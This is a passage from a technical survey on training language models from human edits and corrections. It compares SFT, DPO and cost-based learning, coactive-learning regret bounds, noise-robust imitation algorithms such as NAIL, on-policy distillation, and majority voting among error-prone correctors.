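To use the edit as a cost, the team counts the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn y into y′. This count is the Levenshtein distance, c. A cost model f learns to predict c from x and y, and reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose outputs have the lowest average value of

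f(x, y) + β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

In their analysis, Misra and colleagues replace the cost estimate f with the highest cost predicted by any cost model consistent with the data. Otherwise the policy could exploit outputs for which f underestimates the cost.

The three methods respond differently to the things that editors do:

| What the editor does | Imitation | Preference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
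| Leaves the output alone | Trains on it as if it were right | Has no effect | Counts it as perfect |
| Repairs one of two faults | Teaches the repair and the remaining fault | Favors the better version | Charges for one fault |
| Makes a right answer wrong | Teaches the error | Ranks the error above the right answer | Penalizes the right answer |
| Rewords harmlessly | Teaches the editor's wording | Favors the editor's wording | Charges for every changed word |

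Only preference optimization avoids treating a lack of correction as approval. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much harm an error does. Correcting the day in the summary is a one-word edit, while rewording "wants a refund" as "is asking for their money back" is a six-word edit that keeps the meaning the same.

Deletions are hard to teach by imitation. If an editor deletes a false sentence, the edited text doesn't contain it, so SFT can only raise the probability of the text that comes next in the edited version. DPO directly lowers the probability of the version with the false sentence.

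### What the guarantees assume about editors

Misra and colleagues' analysis makes two assumptions about the editor. The *balance equation* compares how often the editor would make a change with how often the same editor would make the reverse change:

(chance of editing y into y′)/(chance of editing y′ into y) = π\*(y′ | x)/π\*(y | x),

where π\* is the best policy. If an editor would change "Tuesday" to "Thursday" 40% of the time and "Thursday" to "Tuesday" 10% of the time, the best policy must write "Thursday" four times as often. The equation therefore allows for slips.

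However, the "best" policy here, π\*, is the one that minimizes the expected edit distance plus the penalty for moving away from π₀. A fault that editors never notice adds nothing to the edit distance, and if most editors would change the right day to the wrong one, the wrong day counts as better. The equation is also hard to satisfy exactly. To show that it can hold, Misra and colleagues construct an example in which any two different texts are equally far apart, so fixing a comma counts as large an edit as rewriting the page.

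The other assumption is that the editor has at least a minimum chance, γ, of turning any output into the best possible one in a single edit. This is plausible for a one-line summary but not for a ten-page report, where the chance of producing exactly the best text is practically zero.

Under these assumptions, the edited outputs are at most 1 − γ times as far from the best policy as the model's original outputs. Distance here means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. If the model starts at a distance of 0.6 and γ is 0.25, the edited outputs are at most 0.45 away from the best policy. SFT trains the model to imitate the edited outputs, so it is only guaranteed to get within 0.45 of the best policy, however many edits the team collects. Editing the new model's outputs and training again would lower this bound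 to about 0.34.

DPO's guarantee has no such remainder. The balance equation implies that, given two versions of a text, the chance that y′ is the edited one depends only on the difference in their expected edit costs, as DPO assumes. But the number of edits DPO needs grows with a coverage factor, which is large when the new policy produces outputs unlike those in the data. The number also grows steeply with how far the candidate policies can move from π₀.

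The cost method works without the balance equation, but it needs a cost function that is easy to learn and an original model that already writes good outputs reasonably often. If the best policy nearly always gives an answer that the original model gives 1% of the time, the method needs about 100 times as many edits.

In theory, a team should train the model to imitate edits when editors are thorough or the model is already close to the best policy. Training on preferences is safer when editors fix only some of the faults, provided the data cover the kinds of outputs the new policy will produce.

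### Thorough and partial editors

Misra and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated users. They adapted two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Each type of document has hidden preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for an encyclopedia article. The writing model is not given the preferences or the type of document, and has to infer what the user wants from earlier edits.

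A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model simulated the user, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the drafts. A thorough editor revised each draft to meet every hidden preference, while a partial editor applied only a few, chosen at random. Each editor supplied 20,000 training edits for summaries and 10,000 for emails. The thorough editor then revised 200 new outputs from each trained model. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the output, so lower is better.

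| | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, SFT worked much better with the thorough editor, as the theory predicts. For emails, the difference was within the variation between runs. DPO was best for emails, but with the thorough editor it made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off long repetitions before scoring, but some of the damage may have remained.

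Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss, which Misra and colleagues call early ensembling, gave by far the best summaries but helped little with emails when the editor was partial. Their other combination, late ensembling, trains the three models separately. For each new request, it picks the model with the lowest average edit distance so far, after subtracting an allowance that is larger for models it has tried less often. Late ensembling never gave the best result in any column, because it sends some requests to worse models, but it avoided the worst failures. Its largest shortfall from the best method was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for early ensembling. These figures are too close to show which method is better, and the results were similar when a different model simulated the test user. Misra and colleagues did not run the cost method because it was difficult to implement.

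The experiments show how to learn from incomplete edits, but they provide little evidence about learning from wrong ones, because both editors worked toward the same goal, which was a matter of style. Choosing models by edit distance is also risky when editors miss faults, because it favors models whose errors they don't notice.

Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate an editor and found that, when told to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's preferences. They therefore had it first decide whether the draft needed editing. Giving people the same two-step instruction might reduce their needless edits too.

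Gao and colleagues also used edits without training the writing model. Their method, CIPHER, has a language model describe the preference behind each edit, then retrieves descriptions from similar documents and adds them to later prompts. Its outputs needed less editing than those of the methods they compared it with. Users can also read a description such as "prefers short sentences" and correct it if it is wrong, whereas a misunderstanding is much harder to spot and correct once training has changed a model's weights.

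### Edits that only need to help

Coactive learning gives a guarantee that allows for both incomplete and harmful edits. In the original theory, *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), a system proposes an output, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the pair. The user doesn't have to know the best output or give numerical scores.

Let U be the true value of an output to the user, and y\* the best output. An edit is *α-informative* if it achieves at least a fraction α of the possible gain:

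U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α[U(y\*) − U(y)].

Real edits sometimes fall short of their target, so the theory subtracts a slack term, ξ, from the right-hand side. The slack is the size of the shortfall, and it is large when an edit makes the output worse.

The simplest learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, represents each output as a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the output's true value is a weighted sum of them. The learner keeps an estimate of the weights and proposes the output with the highest estimated value. After each edit, it adds the edited version's features to its estimated weights and subtracts the original's features.

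The proof combines two facts about these weights, treated as a vector. First, the learner always proposes its highest-scoring output, so it can't score the edited version higher. Each update therefore points sideways or backward relative to the weight vector, which limits how fast the vector can grow. If no feature vector is longer than R, the weight vector is at most 2R√T long after T edits. Second, the dot product of the learner's weights and the true weights equals the sum of the true improvements from the user's edits. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement grows no faster than √T, and the average improvement per edit must shrink toward zero or below.

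If edits achieve a fixed fraction of the possible gain and their average gain is nearly zero, little gain can be left. The average regret, which is the average shortfall of the learner's outputs from the best ones, is therefore at most

(average slack)/α + 2RW/(α√T),

where W is the length of the true weight vector. The second term disappears as edits accumulate. The first remains, because more edits of the same quality don't reduce the average slack.

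For example, suppose α is 0.5 and the possible gain is 0.4, so each edit should gain at least 0.2. Nine edits in ten gain exactly 0.2 and have no slack. The tenth lowers the value by 0.1, which is 0.3 short of the target, so its slack is 0.3. The average slack is 0.03. Dividing by α, the harmful edits add 0.06 to the bound on average regret, compared with a possible gain of 0.4.

The learner doesn't need to know α, and the bound holds for every choice of α. In this version of the theory, slack can also be negative, so an unusually good edit can make up for a bad one. For more general measures of loss, Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound includes only positive slack, so good edits no longer make up for bad ones.

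The bound also gives a use for the fix and break rates that a team has measured. Suppose that outputs are simply right or wrong, and an editor repairs 70% of wrong outputs and breaks 5% of right ones. On a wrong output the possible gain is 1 and the average gain is 0.7, so α is 0.7 and there is no slack on average. On a right output nothing can be gained and the average loss is 0.05, so the slack is 0.05. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the expected regret obeys the same bound when edits meet the condition only on average. If the learner is right a share p of the time, the bound after many edits is

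1 − p ≤ 0.05p/0.7,

which means that p is at least 93%. This is f/(f + b), the accuracy at which the editor's repairs and breaks cancel out. Under the theory's assumptions, a learner can therefore reach at least this accuracy if the two rates stay constant.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked whether people's behavior provides the kind of feedback the theory needs. Sixteen students answered ten questions using Google, and the researchers moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list. According to independent judges' ratings, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, with most of the rest unchanged. The feedback stayed accurate when the researchers secretly reversed the search results. But clicking a useful link is much easier than repairing a paragraph, so a 10% error rate may be optimistic for edits.

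### Coactive learning with language models

*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to learners that are not weighted sums. The slack term stays the same, and the other term becomes the learner's total error in ranking edits against originals, divided by αT. Nobody has a formula for how fast this error falls in a neural network, so the result guarantees good outputs only if the network learns to rank well.

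Their algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more outputs from the current model, shows the user the one the model has learned to rate highest, and records the user's edited version as better than the original. It updates the model with DPO after every batch of edits, typically 64. Users then edit outputs from the updated model.

Human editors would have been too expensive for these experiments, so Tucker and colleagues used another model, trained to do the task well, as the editor. In one version, the editor sampled several complete answers and returned the one that improved on the learner's output by the smallest amount. In another, it rewrote only the last few tokens. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter model as a general assistant. Both improved, and rewriting only the last five tokens of each summary was enough for the model to learn.

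To add noise, the editor returned its best answer even when all of its answers were worse than the learner's. As the learner improved this happened more often, until over 35% of the "corrections" of summaries and over 45% of those for the assistant made the output worse. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained models' win rates against the original models barely changed:

| | Summaries | Assistant |
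|---|---|---|
| Edits that always improve the output | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Edits that are sometimes worse | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Error-free comparisons of two of the learner's own outputs | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The comparisons in the last row are the usual data for preference training. Edits probably did better because they added text the learner would rarely have written itself, whereas comparisons only rank text it already writes.

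These results do not show that a team can ignore a 45% error rate. The editor chose the best of its bad answers, so most of its mistakes probably did little harm. It also made mistakes mainly when little improvement was possible. At α = 0.5, an edit that loses 0.01 when it could have gained at most 0.05 has a slack of 0.035, about a ninth of the harmful edit's slack in the earlier example. Even the worse answers came from a model that was good at the task, so they may have taught the learner something useful.

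In a smaller experiment, Tucker and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and deliberately inserted wrong preferences. The model kept improving with about 40% of preferences reversed, but the inserted answers were again usually the best of those worse than the learner's own. The model learned faster from stronger edits, and even the weakest edits, with α set to 0.1, worked about as well as ordinary comparisons. A human editor who reverses a medical instruction creates much more slack than any of these experiments tested.

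### Which words to train on

Editors usually leave many words of a text unchanged. If an editor changes 20 tokens of a 400-token answer, ordinary SFT also trains on the other 380, including any errors the editor missed. Restricting the loss to the changed tokens avoids this, but the model still trains on bad repairs and newly introduced errors, since those are in the changed tokens.

When a corrector takes over a coding agent's attempt, the loss should likewise cover only the corrector's turns, because the agent's turns may contain the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. In Lauffer and colleagues' takeover procedure, the stronger model receives the history rewritten in its own format. A person who takes over may also need the agent's record in a readable form, but the training example should keep the format the agent will see when it is used.

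Text before the first change automatically cancels out of the DPO loss, because the original and edited versions have the same words in the same context up to that point, so the words' probabilities are the same. Unchanged words after that point follow different text, so their probabilities do not cancel exactly.

*Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) applies a similar idea to problems that include figures, with a model as the corrector. A program checks the student model's answers. When an answer is wrong, the method gives a teacher model the reference solution and instructs it to edit the answer. It then uses the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens to compute a corrective loss on selected tokens. A human editor shows where the loss should apply by changing some words and leaving others.

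### Human solutions that leave out the work

When a corrector replaces a whole answer, the replacement may be right and still be bad training material. Human experts write for other people and skip steps that a reader can fill in. A model trained to copy such solutions learns to skip the steps too, even though it may need them to reach the answer.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Didactic to Constructive*, observed this with solutions to competition mathematics problems. Their first dataset had solutions from an online community to 417 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. SFT on these solutions made the model better at the training problems but worse at new ones. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, reported a similar loss after SFT on reference solutions to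 738 hard problems. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, fell from 50.3% to 43.1%.

Mendes and colleagues have the model rewrite the expert's solution in its own style before training. A frozen copy of the model is given the problem and the solution and writes out the reasoning in full. For models that produce long reasoning, this copy tends to mention the solution it was given. In that case the ordinary model, which isn't given the solution, proposes each token, and the copy replaces only tokens to which it assigns too low a probability.

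When rewriting, a model that knows the answer can force an argument toward it. To discourage this, Mendes and colleagues use a second frozen copy that sees only the solution's intermediate results, without the reasoning between them, which makes it prone to forcing the argument. Training makes the model more like the copy that sees the full solution and less like the copy that sees only the results.

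This method improved the chance of finding a right answer in repeated attempts by 10–25%. It also worked with 669 olympiad problems and solutions from a coach of the US team, where the task was to write a proof that no program could check. A reasoning model trained on those proofs matched its earlier performance with a quarter to a half of the tokens.

These were complete solutions by skilled people, so the study doesn't show what happens when the expert is wrong. In that case, rewriting would probably make the error harder to spot, because the model would invent plausible steps leading to the wrong answer. A team should check a correction before the model rewrites it, and keep the original so a reviewer can compare the two. Small edits need less rewriting, since most of the text is already the model's own.

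### Forward cross-entropy and reverse KL

Mendes and colleagues measure the distance to the frozen copy with the reverse KL divergence. This requires the corrector's probability for everything the student might write, which is available only because the corrector is a model. When the correctors are people, the practical alternative is *forward cross-entropy*, the average of −log(student's probability) over the corrector's choices. A team can estimate it from samples of the corrector's writing. If a person supplies one token in a state that the student reached, the estimate is the ordinary SFT loss on that token.

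Agrawal and colleagues show that forward cross-entropy also has a theoretical advantage. They consider a choice among three actions, with a teacher that does better than the student on average. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their update formulas with a step size of 0.1, ignoring terms that vanish for very small steps.

| | Excellent action (reward 1) | Mediocre action (reward 0.5) | Bad action (reward 0) | Expected reward |
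|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.325 |
| Student before training | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 0.063 | 0.386 | 0.552 | 0.256 |
| Student after a forward cross-entropy step | 0.075 | 0.410 | 0.515 | 0.280 |

The student chooses the mediocre action nine times as often as the teacher, and reverse KL penalizes it heavily for this. Most of the probability removed from the mediocre action goes to the bad one, which the student already chooses half the time. The student becomes more like the teacher as measured by reverse KL, but its reward falls. Forward cross-entropy moves every probability a tenth of the way to the teacher's, so the reward rises by a tenth of the difference between the teacher's reward and the student's.

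A small forward cross-entropy step of size η changes the reward by about ηΔ, where Δ is the teacher's average reward minus the student's. The proof holds the distribution of states fixed, assumes that the student can move in the teacher's direction, and uses a *natural gradient*, an update whose step size is measured by how much the policy's probabilities change. Ordinary training satisfies these conditions only approximately. Reverse KL often works in practice, but a better teacher alone does not guarantee that it will.

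The same formula predicts harm when Δ is negative. If we treat a whole answer as one action and the "teacher" as the model's draft after an editor has reviewed it, Δ is the net change in accuracy from editing. Editing raised accuracy by 25 points for the model that was right 60% of the time, so a small step of SFT on the reviewed answers should help. It lowered accuracy by 2.75 points for the model that was right 95% of the time, so the same training should make that model worse. This calculation assumes that the team trains on every reviewed answer, including those the editor left unchanged. If the team keeps only the changed answers, the model imitates a different teacher, and Δ may be higher or lower.

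Agrawal and colleagues' full method, DistIL, also attributes later disagreements with the teacher partly to earlier tokens. In their two-step example with reverse KL, an update that considers each step separately never changes the first decision and yields an average reward of 1/3, while an update that also counts later disagreements reaches 2/5. To use this method with people, a team would need corrections at several points along the student's own attempt, because a single takeover doesn't show where the student would have gone wrong next.

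In the experiments, the teacher was a copy of the model that also saw feedback, such as test results or a correct solution. After five hours of training on science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with a reverse KL method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because DistIL did worse without its credit for later disagreements. Training on only the teacher's most likely token did worse than training on its 100 most likely tokens. A human correction also gives only one token per state, so a model will probably learn less from each correction than these models learned from their teachers.

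## Training when the corrector's errors are random

A model that imitates an engineer also imitates the engineer's mistakes. Some of these mistakes are random, and the engineer's other answers can reveal them. If the engineer chooses the same command 98 times out of 100 in the same situation, that command is fairly clearly the right one, and in principle a model can learn to choose it every time. The number of corrections the model needs depends heavily on whether the engineer demonstrates the task or labels the model's own attempts.

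### Slips in demonstrations and in labels

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe such an engineer as a mixture of two policies. At each step, the corrector follows a clean policy π\* with probability 1 − η and a noise distribution ν with probability η:

noisy corrector = (1 − η)π\* + ην.

The learner sees only the noisy corrector's actions, but its goal is to match the clean policy.

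In a demonstration, the corrector's mistakes are carried out. A wrong command at turn 5 alters the files, and every later turn starts from the altered files. Suppose nobody can repair them and the learner is unsure only about the last step of the task. A demonstration is then useful only if every earlier step was right. If the corrector makes a mistake on 2% of steps, the chance of 100 steps without a mistake is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 600 million.

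When the corrector labels the learner's attempt instead, a slip puts a wrong label in the dataset but doesn't change the attempt. A slip at turn 5 therefore doesn't change the chance that the label for turn 6 is right. About 98% of the labels are right, however long the attempt is.

Sriraman and colleagues express the difference in two inequalities. Both limit the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of the learner and those of the clean policy. The learner can't measure this distance, but it can reduce another one, D, which compares the noisy corrector's actions with the learner's own after adding the same noise. For demonstrations, up to a constant,

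distance from clean policy ≤ (1 + ηκ) × D/(1 − η)^(T + 2),

where T is the horizon and D compares complete trajectories. For labels on the learner's attempts,

distance from clean policy ≤ (1 + ηκ) × D/(1 − η)²,

where D compares labels in the states the learner visits. The number κ describes the kind of noise, and it is 1 if the clean policy and the candidates always take the same action in the same state. The factor 1 + ηκ is then 1.02 at a slip rate of 2%. The table leaves it out because it is the same in both formulas.

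| Factor at η = 0.02 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 8 | 600 million |
| Labels on the learner's attempts | 1.04 | 1.04 |

D shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so a factor of 8 means the learner needs eight times as many demonstrations. Sriraman and colleagues prove that no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, even if it knows η and ν exactly. With a clean corrector, Foster and colleagues' bound for demonstrations does not depend on T.

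The slip rate times the horizon, ηT, gives a quick estimate of the danger. If ηT is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and if it is 1, the factor is about 3. The exponential growth also assumes that the corrector cannot recover from a slip, but an engineer who mistypes a command usually sees an error message and retypes it.

### Noise that resembles a legitimate choice

The factor κ matters when the clean policy sometimes makes unusual choices. The noise ν satisfies the *domination condition* if, for every action that the clean policy or a candidate policy might take, the probability of that action under ν is at most κ times the sum of its probabilities under the two policies.

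Suppose that a clerk approves nearly every file, and the learner has two candidate policies. The first sends one file in 1,000 to the legal department, and the second sends one in 1,000 to finance. With a clean corrector, the first referral shows which policy is right, after about 1,000 labels on average. Now suppose the clerk slips 2% of the time, and a quarter of the slips send the file to legal and a quarter to finance. Slips then produce about five referrals to each department per 1,000 labels, and the correct policy adds about one more to one of them. Distinguishing six referrals per 1,000 from five takes about six times as many labels as a clean corrector would require. If the correct policy refers only one file in 10,000, it takes about 50 times as many. These multiples match the factor 1 + ηκ in the formula, which is 6 in the first case (κ = 250) and 51 in the second (κ = 2,500).

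If nothing limits κ, a weaker inequality holds for labels on the learner's attempts:

distance from clean policy ≤ √(T × D)/(1 − η).

Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 with 100 steps and a slip rate of 2% requires D to be about 1,000 times smaller than when κ is 1. This requirement is demanding, but it tightens polynomially as the horizon grows, whereas the worst case for demonstrations is still exponential.

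### NAIL and NAILGUN

The inequalities don't say how to make D small. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for this, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Run the weighted mixture of the candidates on the task.
3. Ask the noisy corrector for a label in every state of the attempt.
4. Calculate how likely each candidate would have been to give these labels, with noise added to its actions. Multiply its weight by the T-th root of that probability.
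5. Return to step 2. After n rounds, pick one round at random and keep its mixture.

The added noise in step 4 protects good candidates from wrong labels. A candidate that always takes the right action gives a wrong label a probability of zero, so one such label would eliminate it. With noise added, the probability might be 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, and later labels can restore the candidate's weight.

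With B candidates, NAIL's expected distance from the clean policy is at most about T√(log B/n)/(1 − η), so doubling the horizon T quadruples the number of attempts n needed for the same guarantee. This is much worse than one would expect from the factor of 1.04, which covers only the step from noisy to clean distances. Another algorithm removes the dependence on T under the domination condition, but the number of attempts it needs grows with B instead of log B. Neither algorithm can run on a language model, which has far too many possible parameter settings to weigh one by one.

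NAIL also has to know η and ν, and without further assumptions nobody can work them out from the labels. A corrector with a perfect policy and 20% noise can produce exactly the same labels as one with 10% noise whose clean policy itself makes the noisy choice 11% of the time. NAILGUN, a variant for unknown noise, therefore assumes that the clean policy always takes the same action in the same state. It also assumes that η is at most α, and that no single action receives more than a share ρ of the noise. At each step it takes the action with the most weight behind it, and it increases a candidate's weight whenever the candidate matches a label. The number of attempts it needs is proportional to

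log B/(1 − α(1 + ρ))²,

whatever the horizon.

The formula requires the right action to be more common than any single wrong one. A corrector who is wrong 60% of the time can still train a good policy if each wrong action accounts for at most a tenth of the errors, although this takes about nine times as many attempts as with a perfect corrector. If the errors are all the same wrong action, learning becomes impossible once the corrector is wrong 50% of the time.

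### Tests on sums and word problems

For their experiments, Sriraman and colleagues trained networks by ordinary gradient descent. Their versions, also called NAIL, keep one idea from the theory, which is that the student always writes its most likely next token. In standard on-policy distillation, the student instead samples its attempts at random from its own probabilities.

The first task was to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7, writing down each running total. The teacher was a small transformer with essentially perfect accuracy. In the noisy condition, a random digit replaced the teacher's answer 20% of the time at each step, and after one wrong total all its later answers were random, so only 0.3% of demonstrations were completely right. SFT and standard distillation learned nothing from more than a million attempts, while both NAIL versions reached 100% accuracy.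 SFT learned fastest when no noise was added to the teacher's answers.

Choosing the most likely token probably matters because a student trained on noisy labels becomes noisy too. The corrector's random digits are sometimes correct by chance, so about 17% of the labels are wrong when the earlier totals are right. A student that samples from what it has learned soon makes an error of its own, which makes the rest of the labels useless. Always writing the most likely total avoids these errors.

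The second task was GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as student. In the "clean" condition, the teacher used ordinary sampling and got 59.9% of the answers right. In the noisy condition, raising the sampling temperature to 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, reduced the teacher's accuracy to 0%. The student's accuracy was 9.1% before training. SFT and standard distillation on the noisy teacher reduced it to 0%, while the NAIL versions raised it somewhat above 9.1%.

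A student can learn from a teacher that never gets a right answer, which illustrates the theory well. But the noise from a high temperature is unusually easy to learn from, because it never changes which token is most likely. The addition task also puts demonstrations at a disadvantage, because the teacher can't recover from a single wrong digit.

With the clean GSM8K teacher, every on-policy method beat SFT by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40%. This advantage can be explained without slips. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) identifies a separate advantage of on-policy training when the student can't represent the teacher's policy, which is likely here because the student is a quarter of the teacher's size.

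### Do people's errors fit the model?

The guarantees hold only if the clean policy always takes the same action in a given situation, or if the rate and distribution of the noise are known. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice decision, but editors vary their wording, and the learner can't tell from the labels alone which variation is noise. A team can reduce the problem by asking for corrections in a fixed form, such as the shortest change that makes the answer right.

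They also need a label in every state of the attempt. In the addition task, a million attempts contain 31 million labels. When a person takes over instead, their slips can spoil the rest of the attempt, so the length of the takeover matters. If the person slips on 2% of turns, a 20-turn takeover has a 67% chance of containing no slip, so short takeovers lose little to slips.

The most doubtful assumption is that errors don't depend on the learner's output. Even without seeing any model output, participants in *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) mislabeled some categories of aerial photographs, and some individual photographs, more often than others. A model's suggestions also influence annotators' labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the overlap between annotators' labels and a language model's rose by 40% or more when annotators saw the model's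 labels.

The effort of correcting can make this worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure when they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. A team could therefore ask one person to flag errors and another to repair them.

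An error in the learner's text can mislead a model that is correcting it. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher model continued a student's wrong solutions to problems the teacher could usually solve. It reached the right answer 82% of the time when it started from the beginning of the problem. When it continued from near the end of the student's text, its accuracy fell to 29%, and half of its failures ended in the student's wrong answer. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when it continued correct solutions, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

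The teacher's slip rate is therefore highest after the student has made a mistake, and on-policy training collects many of its labels there. The factor of 1.04 is based on a slip rate of 2% everywhere, including after mistakes. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a student that trained only on problems it was failing moved closer to its teacher but became less accurate on new problems.

The same teacher was much better at criticizing the student's text than at continuing it. Another model with access to the answer judged 73–81% of the teacher's objections valid, and this share hardly changed as the teacher's own continuations got worse. The student then rewrote its solution from the last error with the teacher's criticism in view. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 54.7% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.1% for standard distillation.

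It also helps to let the corrector start from scratch. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), a teacher model writing a student agent's next action gave an appropriate correction 80.2% of the time when it could write the whole action, but 56.2% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. People may be less easily influenced by the student's work than these models are, but it is probably still better for an engineer to replace a doubtful command than to finish it.

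### Does the teacher's signal matter?

A finding from August 2026 seems to make much of this irrelevant. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's signal for a token is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if it assigns a lower one. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) checked these signals on the final answers of a 1.7-billion-parameter student. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 30.6% of the signals were wrong, meaning they were negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one. With a 235-billion-parameter teacher, 50.6% were wrong, because the signal was negative for nearly all answers, right or wrong.

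Students nevertheless reached similar accuracy whether they trained on all attempts, only those with misleading signals or only those without. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave the same negative signal to the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely. This worked about as well as distillation, whereas a fixed positive signal made the student produce gibberish. They conclude that much of the benefit of distillation may come from suppressing the student's unlikely tokens.

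However, their measure of noise covers only the tokens of the final answer. An attempt may contain thousands of other tokens, and the signals on those could be equally good in all three groups.

It is also unclear whether the student learned anything new. It was trained with its "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning, switched off. An improved version of the teacherless method raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.4% to 48.9%, but switching thinking on gave 46.6% without any training. The method may mostly have brought back long reasoning that the student could already do. Suppressing unlikely tokens can't give a model information it lacks, such as which day a customer named on the phone.

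Later experiments also suggest that the teacher contributes something. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard loss shrinks updates on tokens the student is confident about, so small updates there don't prove that the teacher's signal was uninformative. In *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026), students did better when the suppression was aimed more precisely at tokens that a weak model preferred and the teacher didn't. This precision shouldn't matter if suppressing any unlikely token worked equally well.

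For human corrections, the type of loss matters most. Ding and Zhang studied reverse KL, but training on people's labels requires forward cross-entropy. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses using teachers trained to end a list one item early in about 20% of outputs. The students almost never made this mistake before training. After 42 steps of forward cross-entropy on labels sampled from the teacher, their error rate had risen by 13 to 23 percentage points. With reverse KL, it had risen by less than 0.05 points, although some students picked up the error during longer training.

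A model trained on human labels is therefore likely to copy random errors at roughly the rate people make them. Tests that always take the model's most likely token can miss these errors, because the right choice is still the most likely one. A team should also test with sampled outputs. For tasks with one right answer, it can avoid many of the copied errors by using the most likely token in deployment.

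### Three correctors instead of one

Another way to remove random errors is to do it before training, by having several people correct the same output. If three correctors each make the wrong choice between two options 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

If three correctors are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 10.4%. If the three always err on the same outputs, it stays at 20%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives a formula for the cases in between, assuming that some items are harder than others for everyone. With a correlation of 0.1 between the correctors' errors, the majority is wrong 12.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, it is wrong 16.4% of the time, and most of the benefit is lost. The paper's own three voters were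 language models predicting share prices, and their correlation was 0.96.

Adding voters helps less when their votes are correlated. According to *Odds Law* (2026), the votes of n people with correlation γ are about as consistent as those of n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent people. For γ = 0.1, this number never exceeds 10, however many people vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine model judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On items where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, extra votes only make the wrong answer more certain.

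Voting helps most when the model is already accurate. When the model is right 95% of the time and the editor fixes 40% of its wrong answers but breaks 5% of its right ones, editing lowers accuracy to 92.25%. If the team instead changes an answer only when at least two of three such editors independently make the same change, the fix rate falls slightly, to 35%, but the break rate falls to 0.7% at most. Accuracy then rises to 96.1%, above the model's original 95%.

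*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) treats asking the same person three times as equivalent to asking several annotators, which is true only if all errors are random.

### Second labels or new outputs

Three labels for one output cost about as much as one label for each of three outputs. NAILGUN's formula allows a rough comparison of the two. With two options, ρ is 1, and the number of labeled states needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2α)². Single labels with a 20% error rate give 1/0.6² = 2.8. Majority labels with a 10.4% error rate give 1/0.792² = 1.6, but each requires three labels, so the total is 4.8. The learner needs 72% more labels when each output is labeled three times, even if the correctors err independently.

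Labeling new outputs works better than relabeling old ones because the model combines labels from similar situations. If 50 engineers each label a different case of the same bug, the model's most likely answer will tend to match the majority of their labels.

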